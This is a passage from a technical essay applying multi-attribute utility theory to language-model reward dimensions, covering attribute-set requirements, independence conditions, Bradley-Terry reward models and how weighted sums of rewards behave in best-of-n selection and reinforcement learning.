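# Multi-attribute utility theory's requirements for attribute sets, applied to the reward dimensions of language models

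## Attributes, reward dimensions and what makes a good set

Multi-attribute utility theory is the part of decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically, that deals with choices in which several things matter. The analyst breaks what someone wants into separate scales, scores each option on each scale, and combines the scores into one number. By the mid-1970s analysts had used the method to site nuclear power plants, develop fisheries and control forest pests, according to *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (1976) by Ralph Keeney, one of the theory's founders.

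Developers of language models have arrived at a similar procedure. Many of them score a model's responses on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, multiply each score by a constant, add the results, and train the model to earn higher totals. Decision analysts have spent half a century working out what requirements a list of attributes must meet for such a total to represent what someone values. These requirements apply to any list of attributes, including the reward dimensions of a language model.

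### Objectives, attributes, utility and weights

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) uses a summer vacation as a simple example. The traveller has three objectives: she wants to visit a region she does not know, spend time outdoors, and avoid spending too much. An objective is something the person choosing wants to achieve. An attribute is a scale for how far an option achieves one objective, such as dollars spent or days outdoors. When the options are a language model's responses and a reward model or rule scores them, the attribute is a reward dimension.

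Suppose the traveller is deciding between a lake cabin and a mountain trip. The numbers are invented. Each cell gives the trip's level and then the value of that level to her, on a scale where the worst level under consideration is 0 and the best is 1.

| Attribute | Worst to best level | Weight | Lake cabin | Mountain trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2,500 to $500 | 0.5 | $1,000: 0.75 | $1,700: 0.40 |
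| Days outdoors | 0 to 10 | 0.3 | 4 days: 0.70 | 10 days: 1.00 |
| Newness of the region | known well to never visited | 0.2 | visited once: 0.40 | never visited: 1.00 |
| Total | | | 0.665 | 0.70 |

The step from a level to its value is the single-attribute function. For cost it is a straight line here: every dollar saved is worth the same. For days outdoors it is a curve, because the first few days of hiking matter most to her, so four days out of ten already bring 0.70 of the value. The utility function is the whole rule that turns a trip's three levels into one number. In this case it has the form

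u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + w₃u₃(x₃),

where the x's are the levels, the u's with subscripts are the single-attribute functions and the w's are the weights. This is an additive utility. A weighted sum in the plain sense skips the curves and multiplies the raw levels by constants.

A weight has meaning only relative to the range of the scale it multiplies, though people tend to misread it as the importance of an objective. The 0.5 on cost means that a fall in price from $2,500 to $500 is worth as much to this traveller as moving both other attributes from worst to best. If the trips on offer ran only from $500 to $1,500, the full drop in price would be worth half as much to her, and the weight on cost would have to fall relative to the others, even though she cares about money as much as before.

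Keeney explains that a utility function in the strict sense is also scaled so that an option's expected utility, the average over its possible outcomes, measures how desirable the option is. In his example, one policy is certain to kill half the fish in a stream, while another has an equal chance of killing all of them or none. The expected loss is the same, but most people would prefer the certain loss of half. Averaging raw fish counts would rate the two policies equally, so a utility function needs a suitable curve to represent this preference.

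### Two lists of requirements

The traveller's three objectives came ready-made. Where a list should come from, and when it is good enough, was an early concern of the field: Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, already described a hierarchical procedure for obtaining a relevant list of attributes, with examples from transport and medicine. In 1976 Keeney and Howard Raiffa published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, still the standard text, which gives five requirements for a set of attributes:

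- Complete: the set covers everything that matters to the choice.
- Operational: the people deciding can understand the attributes and use them to score options.
- Decomposable: the evaluation splits into parts that someone can judge separately.
- Non-redundant: no consequence counts under two attributes.
- Minimal: the set is as small as the other four requirements allow.

A year later, Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) gave a shorter version of the requirements in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*: the set should be relevant, inclusive, nonoverlapping and operational. They added that there is generally more than one right set, and that choosing one requires knowing how it will be used in the analysis. For example, a list of attributes that describes responses well to a reader may be a poor choice if the scores will be added together.

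The second list concerns each attribute on its own. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that analysts typically give the choice of attributes too little thought, and name five desirable properties. Franco and Montibeller (2010) define them in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*. An unambiguous attribute has a clear relation between consequences and the levels that describe them. A comprehensive one covers the full range of consequences the options could have. A direct one describes those consequences as directly as possible. An attribute is operational if people can get the information it needs in practice and can use it to make trade-offs. It is understandable if people can understand the consequences and trade-offs and explain them to others.

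*Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, a study by Marttunen, Haag and colleagues of how to shorten overlong lists of objectives, describes the properties of attributes as similar to the characteristics of a good set. Comparing the properties with the characteristics shows that this is about half right.

| Fault | Requirement on the set (Keeney and Raiffa) | Requirement on one attribute (Keeney and Gregory) |
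|---|---|---|
| Something that matters goes unscored | complete | comprehensive |
| The score is unreliable or means something other than its name | operational | operational, unambiguous, understandable, direct |
| The total counts one consequence twice | non-redundant | no counterpart |
| Nobody can judge one part without looking at the rest | decomposable | no counterpart |
| The list is longer than the choice needs | minimal | no counterpart |

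The two lists match closely on measurability. An attribute is measurable, or "operational" in decision analysts' terms, if it can be scored reliably and its score measures what its name says. Both lists also require coverage, but at different levels. A set is incomplete if it has no safety attribute, while a safety attribute is not comprehensive if its scale ends at "mildly harmful" and some responses are far worse. The remaining requirements concern relations between attributes, so a developer can't check them by inspecting each attribute separately. Five attributes can be well defined, each with a clear scale and worked examples, and the set can still count one thing twice and leave out another.

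This kind of redundancy is common even when experts choose the attributes. The review *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, which covers scoring systems for rare-disease medicines, describes one model with separate criteria for clinical effectiveness, health benefits and cost-effectiveness. Each criterion looks reasonable alone, but effectiveness contributes to all three, so the model counts it three times.

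Incompleteness is harder to notice, because every attribute on the list can be sound while others are missing. Bond and colleagues asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them, then showed them a longer master list. Participants had left out roughly half of the objectives they now recognised as their own, and they rated the missing ones about as important as those they had listed themselves. If people omit this much when making their own important decisions, a research team's short list of attributes for judging answers to millions of strangers' questions is unlikely to be complete.

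Adding attributes freely is the obvious remedy, but it creates other problems. Marttunen and colleagues describe public decisions in which every party wants its concern on the list and the list becomes too long for participants to take in. They also point to splitting bias. When an analyst divides one objective into two, people often give the two parts more combined weight than they gave the whole, though the information is the same. The British government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends as few criteria as a well-founded decision allows. It reports that six to twenty is typical, with more than a hundred for something like a nuclear waste site. Many reward models for language models have about five dimensions.

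### Preferential independence belongs to the person

Textbook checklists often add preferential independence. Keeney defines a pair of attributes as preferentially independent of the rest if someone's preferences among combinations of the two don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. In the holiday example, cost and days outdoors would be preferentially independent of newness if the traveller would pay the same for an extra day's hiking in a familiar region as in a new one.

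One traveller may well feel that way, but her brother finds familiar trails dull and would pay for extra days only somewhere new. They can use the same three attributes with the same scales, yet the condition holds only for her. It depends on a person's preferences over the attributes, so nobody can tell from the list alone whether it holds. This is why Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, has the analyst verify such assumptions with the decision maker in each problem.

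The literature sometimes misstates this condition. The review of orphan-drug models summarises a professional guideline as calling for criteria that are "independent of preferences", rather than preferentially independent of one another. The condition also fails often enough to matter. *Incorporating MCDA into HTA*, a paper on scoring medical technologies, calls preferential dependence a common problem in the field, where adding scores is by far the most usual way to combine them.

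The choice of attributes still has some influence on whether preferences are independent. Franco and Montibeller note that an analyst who finds dependence may restructure the objectives to remove it. If the brother replaced "days outdoors" with "days on trails he has not walked", for example, much of his dependence might disappear. This is roughly how independence relates to decomposability. The list-maker can look for parts that people are able to judge separately, but whether they do so depends on the people. Theorems establish which independence conditions justify a sum and which justify only something weaker.

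### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

Some objectives have an obvious scale, and others need one made for them. Franco and Montibeller illustrate natural, constructed and proxy attributes with a firm choosing a site for a factory in Brazil. Logistic costs in US dollars are a natural attribute because the scale is in general use and everyone reads it the same way. The availability of skilled labour has no such scale, so the analysts constructed one from written descriptions, ranging from wide availability of workers from similar plants in the region to a site where the firm would have to train all its new employees. For the prospect of planning permission, they used a proxy attribute, the number of months the application would take, which correlates with what the firm cares about but does not measure it directly.

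They advise preferring direct attributes to proxies, and natural attributes to constructed ones where a clear natural one exists. Proxies make the weights harder to set. Keeney and Raiffa argued, as *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* recounts, that judging utility over proxies takes complex inferences which may exceed the human capacity for consistent judgment. Someone weighing the cost of pollution control against cases of illness already faces a hard moral question. If the illness is replaced by a proxy, such as tons of a pollutant emitted, she must also estimate in her head how many people each ton makes ill while she answers that question.

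Few reward dimensions are natural attributes. The length of a response in words is one, and whether a program passes its tests is another. Helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 is a constructed attribute, and its quality depends on how well the descriptions of the five levels separate real responses. When a neural network predicts the rating a person would have given, the prediction is also called helpfulness, but it is a proxy for the constructed scale. Errors can enter through both the scale and the prediction.

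### Means and ends

Decision analysts also separate fundamental objectives, which someone values for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. The usual test is to keep asking why an objective matters. Suppose the traveller adds "stay close to home" to her list. If a short drive matters only because it saves fuel, closeness is a means to low cost, and a sum that includes both counts the fuel twice. If long drives also exhaust her, cost does not capture the exhaustion, and hours in the car would be a better attribute for it than closeness.

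Verbosity raises the same question for language models. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human-rated responses, scores it alongside helpfulness. People may value length because longer answers have room for more of what the user needs. Length is then a means to helpfulness, and the helpfulness score already includes any good it does. A separate positive weight on verbosity would count that good twice and also reward length that does no good. People may instead care about length because reading takes time, which they value for its own sake. Verbosity is then a proxy for a fundamental objective and should be included with a negative weight, provided that the raters did not already lower helpfulness scores for long-winded answers. Because verbosity has the same name and scale in both cases, telling them apart requires knowing what the raters valued and what they had in mind while scoring.

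*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* observes that in many settings the decision maker receives a list of attributes with no opportunity to consider her fundamental objectives. People hired to rate chatbot responses against a guideline are usually in this position.

### How reward models turn scores into training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a number. They need a reward model because training involves far more responses than people could read.

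The most common kind learns from comparisons. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers fit the scores with a model of pairwise choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. The size of a difference reflects how reliably raters agree on a choice,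 not necessarily how much the choice matters to them. For example, nearly everyone will prefer the version of a response without a typo, even if the typo matters little to them.

A comparison yields a single overall score that hides the raters' trade-offs. The alternative most relevant to attribute sets is a regression model with one output per attribute. Raters score each response separately for helpfulness, correctness and so on, and training reduces the squared difference between the model's outputs and those ratings. Both of the usual ways of using a reward model need a single number, so someone has to combine the outputs, usually with a weighted sum.

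The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every weight or applying any increasing function to the total doesn't change which response is chosen.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more probable. Without restraint the policy would drift toward odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. The policy π is trained to maximise

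average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the starting model, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A response that leads another by β therefore gains on it by a factor of about 2.7, and one that leads by 2β gains by about 7.4. Doubling all the weights now has the same effect as halving β.

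So reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of the differences between totals, while best-of-n selection depends only on their order. Reinforcement learning also judges a policy by its average score. A policy produces responses at random, so a decision analyst would call it a gamble. Apart from the penalty, training treats a policy that alternates between excellent and terrible answers as equal to one that always gives mediocre answers, if their average scores match. Keeney's question about the fish applies here too, because users may not be indifferent between the two policies.

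One can ask of each attribute set that developers have built whether anyone's preferences over responses could fit a weighted sum of its attributes. If they could not, the fix depends on the problem. Developers can add a missing attribute, replace a scale that covers too little of the range, apply a curve to a scale whose equal steps differ in value, or change a bad weight. But if the value of a clearer answer depends on whether the answer is true, no choice of weights will make the sum fit.

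## When a weighted sum can represent a preference

Scoring responses with a weighted sum assumes a good deal about the preferences behind the scores. Decision theorists have divided these assumptions into conditions, ordered from weak to strong, and proved which formula each one permits. The weaker conditions concern how outcomes are ranked when they are known for certain. Best-of-n selection needs only these conditions, while reinforcement learning also needs conditions on preferences between gambles because it works with average total reward.

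### Rankings of sure outcomes

The weakest condition is weak separability: a better level of one attribute stays better whatever the levels of the others. Write ≿ for "is at least as good as", and list a response's levels on three attributes as (a, b, c). For the first attribute, the condition is

(a, b, c) ≿ (a′, b, c) exactly when (a, b′, c′) ≿ (a′, b′, c′).

One could ask a rater: "You prefer the longer of these two correct answers. If both were wrong, would you still prefer the longer one?" Someone who wants detail from a correct answer and brevity from a wrong one violates the condition. A well-known example, which Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) repeat in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, is the diner whose choice between red and white wine depends on the main course. If weak separability holds for every attribute, the preference has the form

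u(x₁, …, xₙ) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)),

where F increases in each of its arguments. F could be a sum, a product or something more complicated, so weak separability alone doesn't justify adding.

Preferential independence is stronger because it also restricts trade-offs. Take two responses with the same level on one attribute. Moving both to another shared level must not reverse the preference between them:

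(a, b, c) ≿ (a, b′, c′) exactly when (a′, b, c) ≿ (a′, b′, c′).

The question for a rater is now: "Both answers are correct, and you prefer the polished one to the one that expresses uncertainty. Would you still prefer the polished one if both contained the same mistake?"

Grabisch and Labreuche show how easily this can fail, using a school that ranks students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages. The school cares about science, so among students with 40 in mathematics, it prefers one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages. Among students with 80 in mathematics, it reverses that preference, because their mathematics mark already shows scientific ability. If u₂ and u₃ are the utilities of the physics and languages marks, an additive ranking would need u₂(90) + u₃(60) to be greater than u₂(60) + u₃(90) for the first preference and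 smaller for the second. No weights or utility curves can satisfy both. Weak separability still holds, because the school always prefers a higher mark in any subject when the other marks are equal.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved around 1960 that, with three or more attributes that matter, preferential independence is almost enough for an additive ranking. If it holds throughout, there are single-attribute functions such that

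x ≿ y exactly when u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) ≥ u₁(y₁) + … + uₙ(yₙ).

The functions are unique except that one can stretch them all by the same factor and shift each one up or down. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) set out the remaining requirements in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*. The main one is solvability, which means roughly that a small enough adjustment on one attribute can always turn a near-tie into an exact tie. Whole-number ratings from 0 to 4 are too coarse to guarantee this, but a reward model's decimal scores can come much closer. The theorem also doesn't cover strict priorities. If no gain in helpfulness could make up for the slightest loss of safety, no sum would represent the ranking.

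The theorem also assumes that the attributes can occur in every combination. Abdellaoui and Gonzales point out that these combinations need not exist, as long as the person can imagine them. But a rater may struggle to imagine a response that is perfectly helpful and completely incoherent, and her answers about such a response will mean little.

Testing every set of attributes would take a long time, since five attributes have 30 subsets to check against the rest. W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that if two sets overlap and each is preferentially independent of the attributes outside it, then so are their union, their intersection and the parts they do not share. For attributes A to E, testing the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE is therefore enough. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, proved the corresponding result for gambles.

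### Why two attributes need a further condition

With only two attributes, fixing one leaves a single attribute to vary. Preferential independence then requires no more than weak separability, and it places no restriction on trade-offs. The missing requirement is the Thomsen condition. Writing ~ for indifference, it is

if (x₁, z₂) ~ (z₁, y₂) and (z₁, x₂) ~ (y₁, z₂), then (x₁, x₂) ~ (y₁, y₂).

Double cancellation is the same condition with ≿ in place of ~.

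Suppose a rater scores helpfulness h and safety s from 0 to 4, and values a response at h + s + min(h, s), so that the weaker score counts twice. Higher scores are always better for her. She is indifferent between (3, 0) and (1, 1), both worth 3, and between (1, 2) and (4, 0), both worth 4. If some sum of curves represented her ranking, then

u₁(3) + u₂(0) = u₁(1) + u₂(1) and u₁(1) + u₂(2) = u₁(4) + u₂(0).

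Adding the two equations and cancelling leaves u₁(3) + u₂(2) = u₁(4) + u₂(1). An additive ranking would therefore require her to be indifferent between (3, 2) and (4, 1), but she values the first at 7 and the second at 6. Her answers to three questions are enough to show that no additive ranking fits her preferences.

This condition is unnecessary when there is a third attribute, such as clarity, because a rater can measure a step in helpfulness and a step in harmlessness against the same step in clarity. Preferential independence guarantees that neither measurement depends on the level of the remaining attribute. Developers who score only helpfulness and harmlessness can't make this comparison, so they need to check trade-offs directly.

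### From rankings to gambles

A sum that ranks responses correctly can still misrank gambles between them. Suppose a user values responses by the product of helpfulness and correctness, both positive. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding log-scores ranks responses exactly as she does, and her preferences pass all the tests so far. But averaging these sums can rank gambles differently from averaging the products. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which uses only the ranking of responses, but reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so the developer would have to turn the sum back into a product before averaging.

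The first condition on gambles is utility independence. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences over gambles on it do not change with their fixed levels. In a formula, with y for the attribute and z for all the others,

u(y, z) = f(z) + g(z)·h(y), where g(z) > 0.

The other attributes can shift and stretch the curve for y but can't bend it. To test this, one asks a rater, "If both answers are fully correct, what guaranteed level of helpfulness would be as good to you as a coin flip between the worst and the best?" One then repeats the question for answers that are half correct and for answers that are wrong. If the rater gives about the same level each time, helpfulness is utility independent of correctness for her.

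People without mathematical training can answer such questions. Keeney put them to the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. She had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training. Her two attributes were the share of requested blood that the hospital lacked and the share that went out of date. Keeney confirmed utility independence with her and built a utility function that represented her preferences reasonably well.

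Utility independence implies preferential independence for the same set of attributes, because a sure outcome is a gamble with only one possible result. The reverse doesn't hold. Keeney's main theorem combines the two. Take three or more attributes and choose one of them. If it is utility independent of all the rest, and each pair that contains it is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes, then the utility function has one of only two forms. The first is additive:

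u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ).

The second is multiplicative:

1 + k·u(x) = (1 + k·k₁u₁(x₁)) × … × (1 + k·kₙuₙ(xₙ)).

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and kᵢ is the utility of a response that is best on attribute i and worst on everything else. For two attributes, utility independence in both directions gives the same pair of forms, and the multiplicative one expands to

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂.

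The last term is the interaction. If the kᵢ add up to 1, then k is zero and the utility is additive. If they add up to less than 1, k is positive and the attributes are complements, so having both is worth more than the sum of the separate gains. If they add up to more than 1, k lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes are substitutes, so either one alone supplies much of the value. The analyst asks the same questions for either form, because k follows from the other constants. A developer with enough information to justify a sum can therefore also build the multiplicative form.

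*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) illustrates the difference with someone who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. She prefers a better chance of health whether she is rich or poor, and a better chance of wealth whether she is healthy or sick, so utility independence holds both ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, the constants are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6 and make k equal to 5. *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 1997) observes that lowering the 5 to a 3 would make her utility additive. Her ranking of the four outcomes would stay the same, so no one could distinguish the two cases by asking her only about sure outcomes.

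If single attributes are utility independent of the rest but groups of attributes are not, a more general multilinear form applies, with a separate constant for each attribute and each combination of attributes. Five attributes would need 31 constants. Keeney reports one early use with three attributes, in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings by cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers compared each pilot's fitted function with his choices within forty pairs of landings and found the results satisfactory.

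### A policy is a gamble over responses

Additive independence, the condition that singles out the additive form, comes from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. It requires a person to be indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute the same probabilities, however the levels are paired up. It holds exactly when

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ), with expected utility as the guide to choice.

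The test question offers a rater two coin flips. One gives her a response that is either best on both attributes or worst on both. The other gives her a response that is best on one attribute and worst on the other, with the coin deciding which is which. Under additive independence, she is indifferent between the two flips. Abdellaoui and Gonzales show that one such indifference is enough to establish additive independence if the attributes have already passed the tests for utility independence and the levels differ in value. Without utility independence, the indifference has to hold for every combination of levels.

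This question describes what happens in training. A policy assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines it, and in decision theory such a distribution is a gamble. The expected value of a weighted sum of scores s₁ to sₙ is

E[w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ] = w₁E[s₁] + … + wₙE[sₙ].

The right-hand side contains only the average of each score. Apart from the penalty for departing from the starting model, the training objective therefore has the same value whether helpfulness and safety occur in the same responses or in different ones.

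Two hypothetical policies answer questions about mixing cleaning products. Policy A's answers are clear and safe half the time, and useless and dangerous the other half. Policy B's answers are clear but dangerous half the time, and safe but useless the other half. Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
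| Average safety | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility if k₁ = k₂ = 0.3 (k ≈ 4.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected utility if k₁ = k₂ = 0.7 (k ≈ −0.8) | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Any other weights in the sum would also produce a tie. The person with constants of 0.3 prefers A because she wants answers that are both helpful and safe, while the person with constants of 0.7 prefers B because he mainly wants to avoid answers that are neither. In general, A is worth ½ and B is worth ½(k₁ + k₂), so a rater's choice between them shows whether her constants add up to more or less than 1.

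A weighted sum still scores a clear, safe answer above either mixed answer, and training makes clear, safe answers more likely. The tie matters when the model can't produce such answers reliably and training affects which pattern of failures it ends up with.

Average scores can then mislead. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, give an example with utility equal to the product of two scores. The first plan produces (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances. The second produces (1, 0) a quarter of the time, (0, 1) a quarter of the time, and (⅓, ⅓) half the time. The first plan has the higher average on both attributes, ½ against 5/12, but its expected utility is 0, while the second plan's is 1/18. A training run could therefore improve every average that developers monitor and still leave a user with this utility function worse off.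 Ha and Haddawy also prove that this can't happen if the scores vary independently within each plan and each attribute is utility independent. Developers can check the first condition from their policy's own responses.

### Straight lines and the meaning of weights

Additive utility allows any single-attribute functions. A weighted sum of raw scores allows only straight lines:

u(x) = c + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

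A weighted sum of raw scores requires utility to be linear in each score. To test this for correctness, one can ask whether a person would prefer an answer certain to score 2 out of 4 or a coin flip between answers scoring 0 and 4, with everything else equal. If utility is linear, the person will be indifferent here and for every similar coin flip along the scale. Even if the sum is used only to rank answers, linearity requires fixed exchange rates between attributes. If one point of correctness makes up for two points of clarity among poor answers, it must do so among excellent ones too.

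A weighted sum of raw scores is likely to fail for verbosity, because many readers want an answer that is neither too short nor too long. Their utility for length rises and then falls. An additive utility function can represent this preference, but one that is linear in length must always favor either the longest or the shortest answer if the other attributes are equal. Applying nonlinear transformations to the scores before adding them can fix this.

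The constants in a raw sum also depend on the units. If attribute i has range Rᵢ from worst to best and all the weights are positive, its share of the total is

kᵢ = wᵢRᵢ / (w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ).

Suppose a developer gives a weight of 1 to correctness, scored from 0 to 4, and a weight of 1 to format, scored 0 or 1. Correctness then accounts for 0.8 of the maximum total score and format for 0.2, so equal weights do not give them equal importance. If a colleague later rescales correctness to run from 0 to 100 without changing the weights, format's share falls to about 0.01.

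Sound methods for setting weights therefore take the ranges into account. In one question that Ha and Haddawy describe, the rater compares a guaranteed response that is best on one attribute only with a gamble between a response that is best on everything and one that is worst on everything. She states the probability of getting the best response at which she would be indifferent between the two options, and that probability is the attribute's share of the total weight. In another question, she identifies improvements on two attributes that she values equally, which gives the ratio of their weights.

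When people rate how important an attribute is, they don't specify the range over which it varies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who rated the importance of seven attributes, such as safety and helpfulness, and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People who gave an attribute high priority did not put more weight on text features designed to measure it. They did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute, so the ratings carried some information, and crude text measures may explain part of the mismatch between ratings and scores. Average importance was 89.6 out of 100 for helpfulness and 80.5 for safety, but nobody could turn these numbers into weights without knowing how bad an unsafe response each person had in mind.

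Some training methods change the effective weights after the developer has chosen them. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on translating symbolic music into programs, warns that high-variance components can dominate a weighted sum regardless of the intended weights. *GDPO* (2026) introduces a method that rescales each reward separately, within the group of responses to the same prompt, before adding the rewards together. The method improved training on both correctness and format in a task where models call software tools.

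Rescaling each reward separately makes the trade-off between rewards vary from prompt to prompt. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo et al., 2026) shows that separate rescaling in effect divides each weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.25 on another, a point of helpfulness counts four times as much on the second. The trade-off then depends on which responses the model happened to write. If the developer set the weights with the scores' ranges in mind, it would often be correct for a high-variance score to dominate, because the responses differ most in value on that score. Rescaling is easier to defend when the original units were arbitrary.

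### Correlation, redundancy and dependence

Correlation, redundancy and preferential dependence are different properties, and reward dimensions can have one without the others. Reward dimensions often rise and fall together, but this alone doesn't show that a sum counts something twice.

A weighted sum can properly credit two attributes even if their scores correlate across a collection of responses. Strong models tend to write answers that are both correct and clear, so these scores correlate, but a reader can still value correctness and clarity separately. The expected total is the sum of the expected scores whatever their correlation. Correlation does make it harder to estimate weights from people's choices, because when two scores always move together, the choices don't reveal how much people value each attribute.

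Redundancy depends on what the attributes measure. A length penalty is redundant if raters have already lowered helpfulness scores for long-winded answers. Helpfulness and length may still have zero correlation, because longer answers also contain more useful material and the two effects cancel. A developer who looked only for high correlations would miss the redundancy.

Dependence here describes a person's preferences, so a reader who values clarity only in correct answers has dependent preferences even if clarity and correctness are statistically unrelated in every dataset. Using the word "independence" for both preferences and statistics makes the two kinds easy to confuse. Keeney and Raiffa compared the role of utility independence to that of independence in probability theory, but Shoham argues that the analogy is misleading because the two have fundamentally different properties.

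Treating correlation as double counting can turn a positive weight negative, as an experiment by Olaleye and colleagues shows. Their method, called whitening, converts correlated scores into uncorrelated components and applies the weights to those. In a mathematics task, the accuracy and format rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 and weights of 1.0 and 0.3. Whitening changed the weights on the standardised scores to 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalised correct formatting, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

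Olaleye and colleagues prove this result more generally. For two rewards with weights a > b > 0, the smaller weight turns negative whenever the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 here. In tool-calling tasks with three or four rewards, the method reached higher training reward than the comparison method in all ten paired runs, but accuracy on new problems didn't improve. Olaleye and colleagues note that no correction is needed if the developer means the weights to apply to the raw rewards. Decision analysts also interpret the weights this way.

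### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best theoretical defence of addition comes from a theorem about societies. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the result to an artificial agent with several objectives. It has two premises. Each objective's preferences over gambles, and the overall preferences, must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. And if every objective is indifferent between two gambles, the overall preference must be indifferent too, a requirement known as Pareto indifference. It follows that

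V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p)

for every gamble p, where V is the overall expected utility and the Vᵢ are the expected utilities for the separate objectives.

Pareto indifference requires two gambles with the same expected scores to tie, so a gamble's overall value can depend only on those scores. If a coin flip decides between two gambles, each expected score of the mixture is halfway between the original two, and by the axioms so is the overall value. The same holds at any other odds, so the overall value must be a weighted sum of the expected scores plus a constant, a form the argument derives without assuming addition. For a developer with a helpfulness score and a safety score, this appears to show that a weighted sum is the only rational way to combine them.

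The argument here depends mostly on Pareto indifference. This premise is persuasive for societies, because if no member cares which of two policies the government adopts, it is hard to find anyone for whose sake one would be better. That reason doesn't apply to reward dimensions, because they are not people. The two cleaning-product policies have the same expected helpfulness and the same expected safety, so Pareto indifference requires an overall tie. But a user who wants both qualities in the same answer can reasonably reject that tie without violating the axioms of expected utility. When applied to attributes, Pareto indifference already contains additive independence, so it can't provide separate support for it.

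The theorem also requires each score to be a utility over gambles, but Bradley–Terry scores come only from choices between single responses, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Suppose answer A states the wrong dose of a medicine and contains a typo. Answer B corrects only the typo, and C corrects both errors. If 95% of raters prefer B to A and 95% prefer C to B, then with A's score set to 0, B scores 2.9 and C scores 5.9. A coin flip between A and C therefore has the same expected score as getting B for certain. Almost anyone would prefer the coin flip, because it offers an even chance of the right dose and risks only a typo.

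Pitis notes that any increasing transformation of a score preserves its ranking, but only a straight-line one keeps it a utility over gambles. Ratings from 0 to 4 don't establish such a utility either, because nobody asks the raters whether a certain 2 is as good as a coin flip between 0 and 4. When many raters contribute comparisons, the learned score isn't any one person's preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a summary of an aggregation rule, which depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and fitted the model.

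Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities, which is a serious restriction among people who disagree about the facts. Reward dimensions meet this requirement automatically, because a single policy supplies the probabilities for all of them. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a preference only slightly violates the theorem's Pareto premise, the correct rule is still close to linear. A utility with a small k can therefore be replaced by a sum with little loss, and sums are often good approximations in practice even when the conditions fail.

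*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning and uses it to show that no single reward can express some common goals. These include maximising the worst of several average scores, and maximising one score first and using the next only to break ties, except in special cases where only one of the rewards matters. A developer who wants safety to take absolute priority over helpfulness can't get exactly that by giving safety a large weight.

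### Allowing chosen interactions

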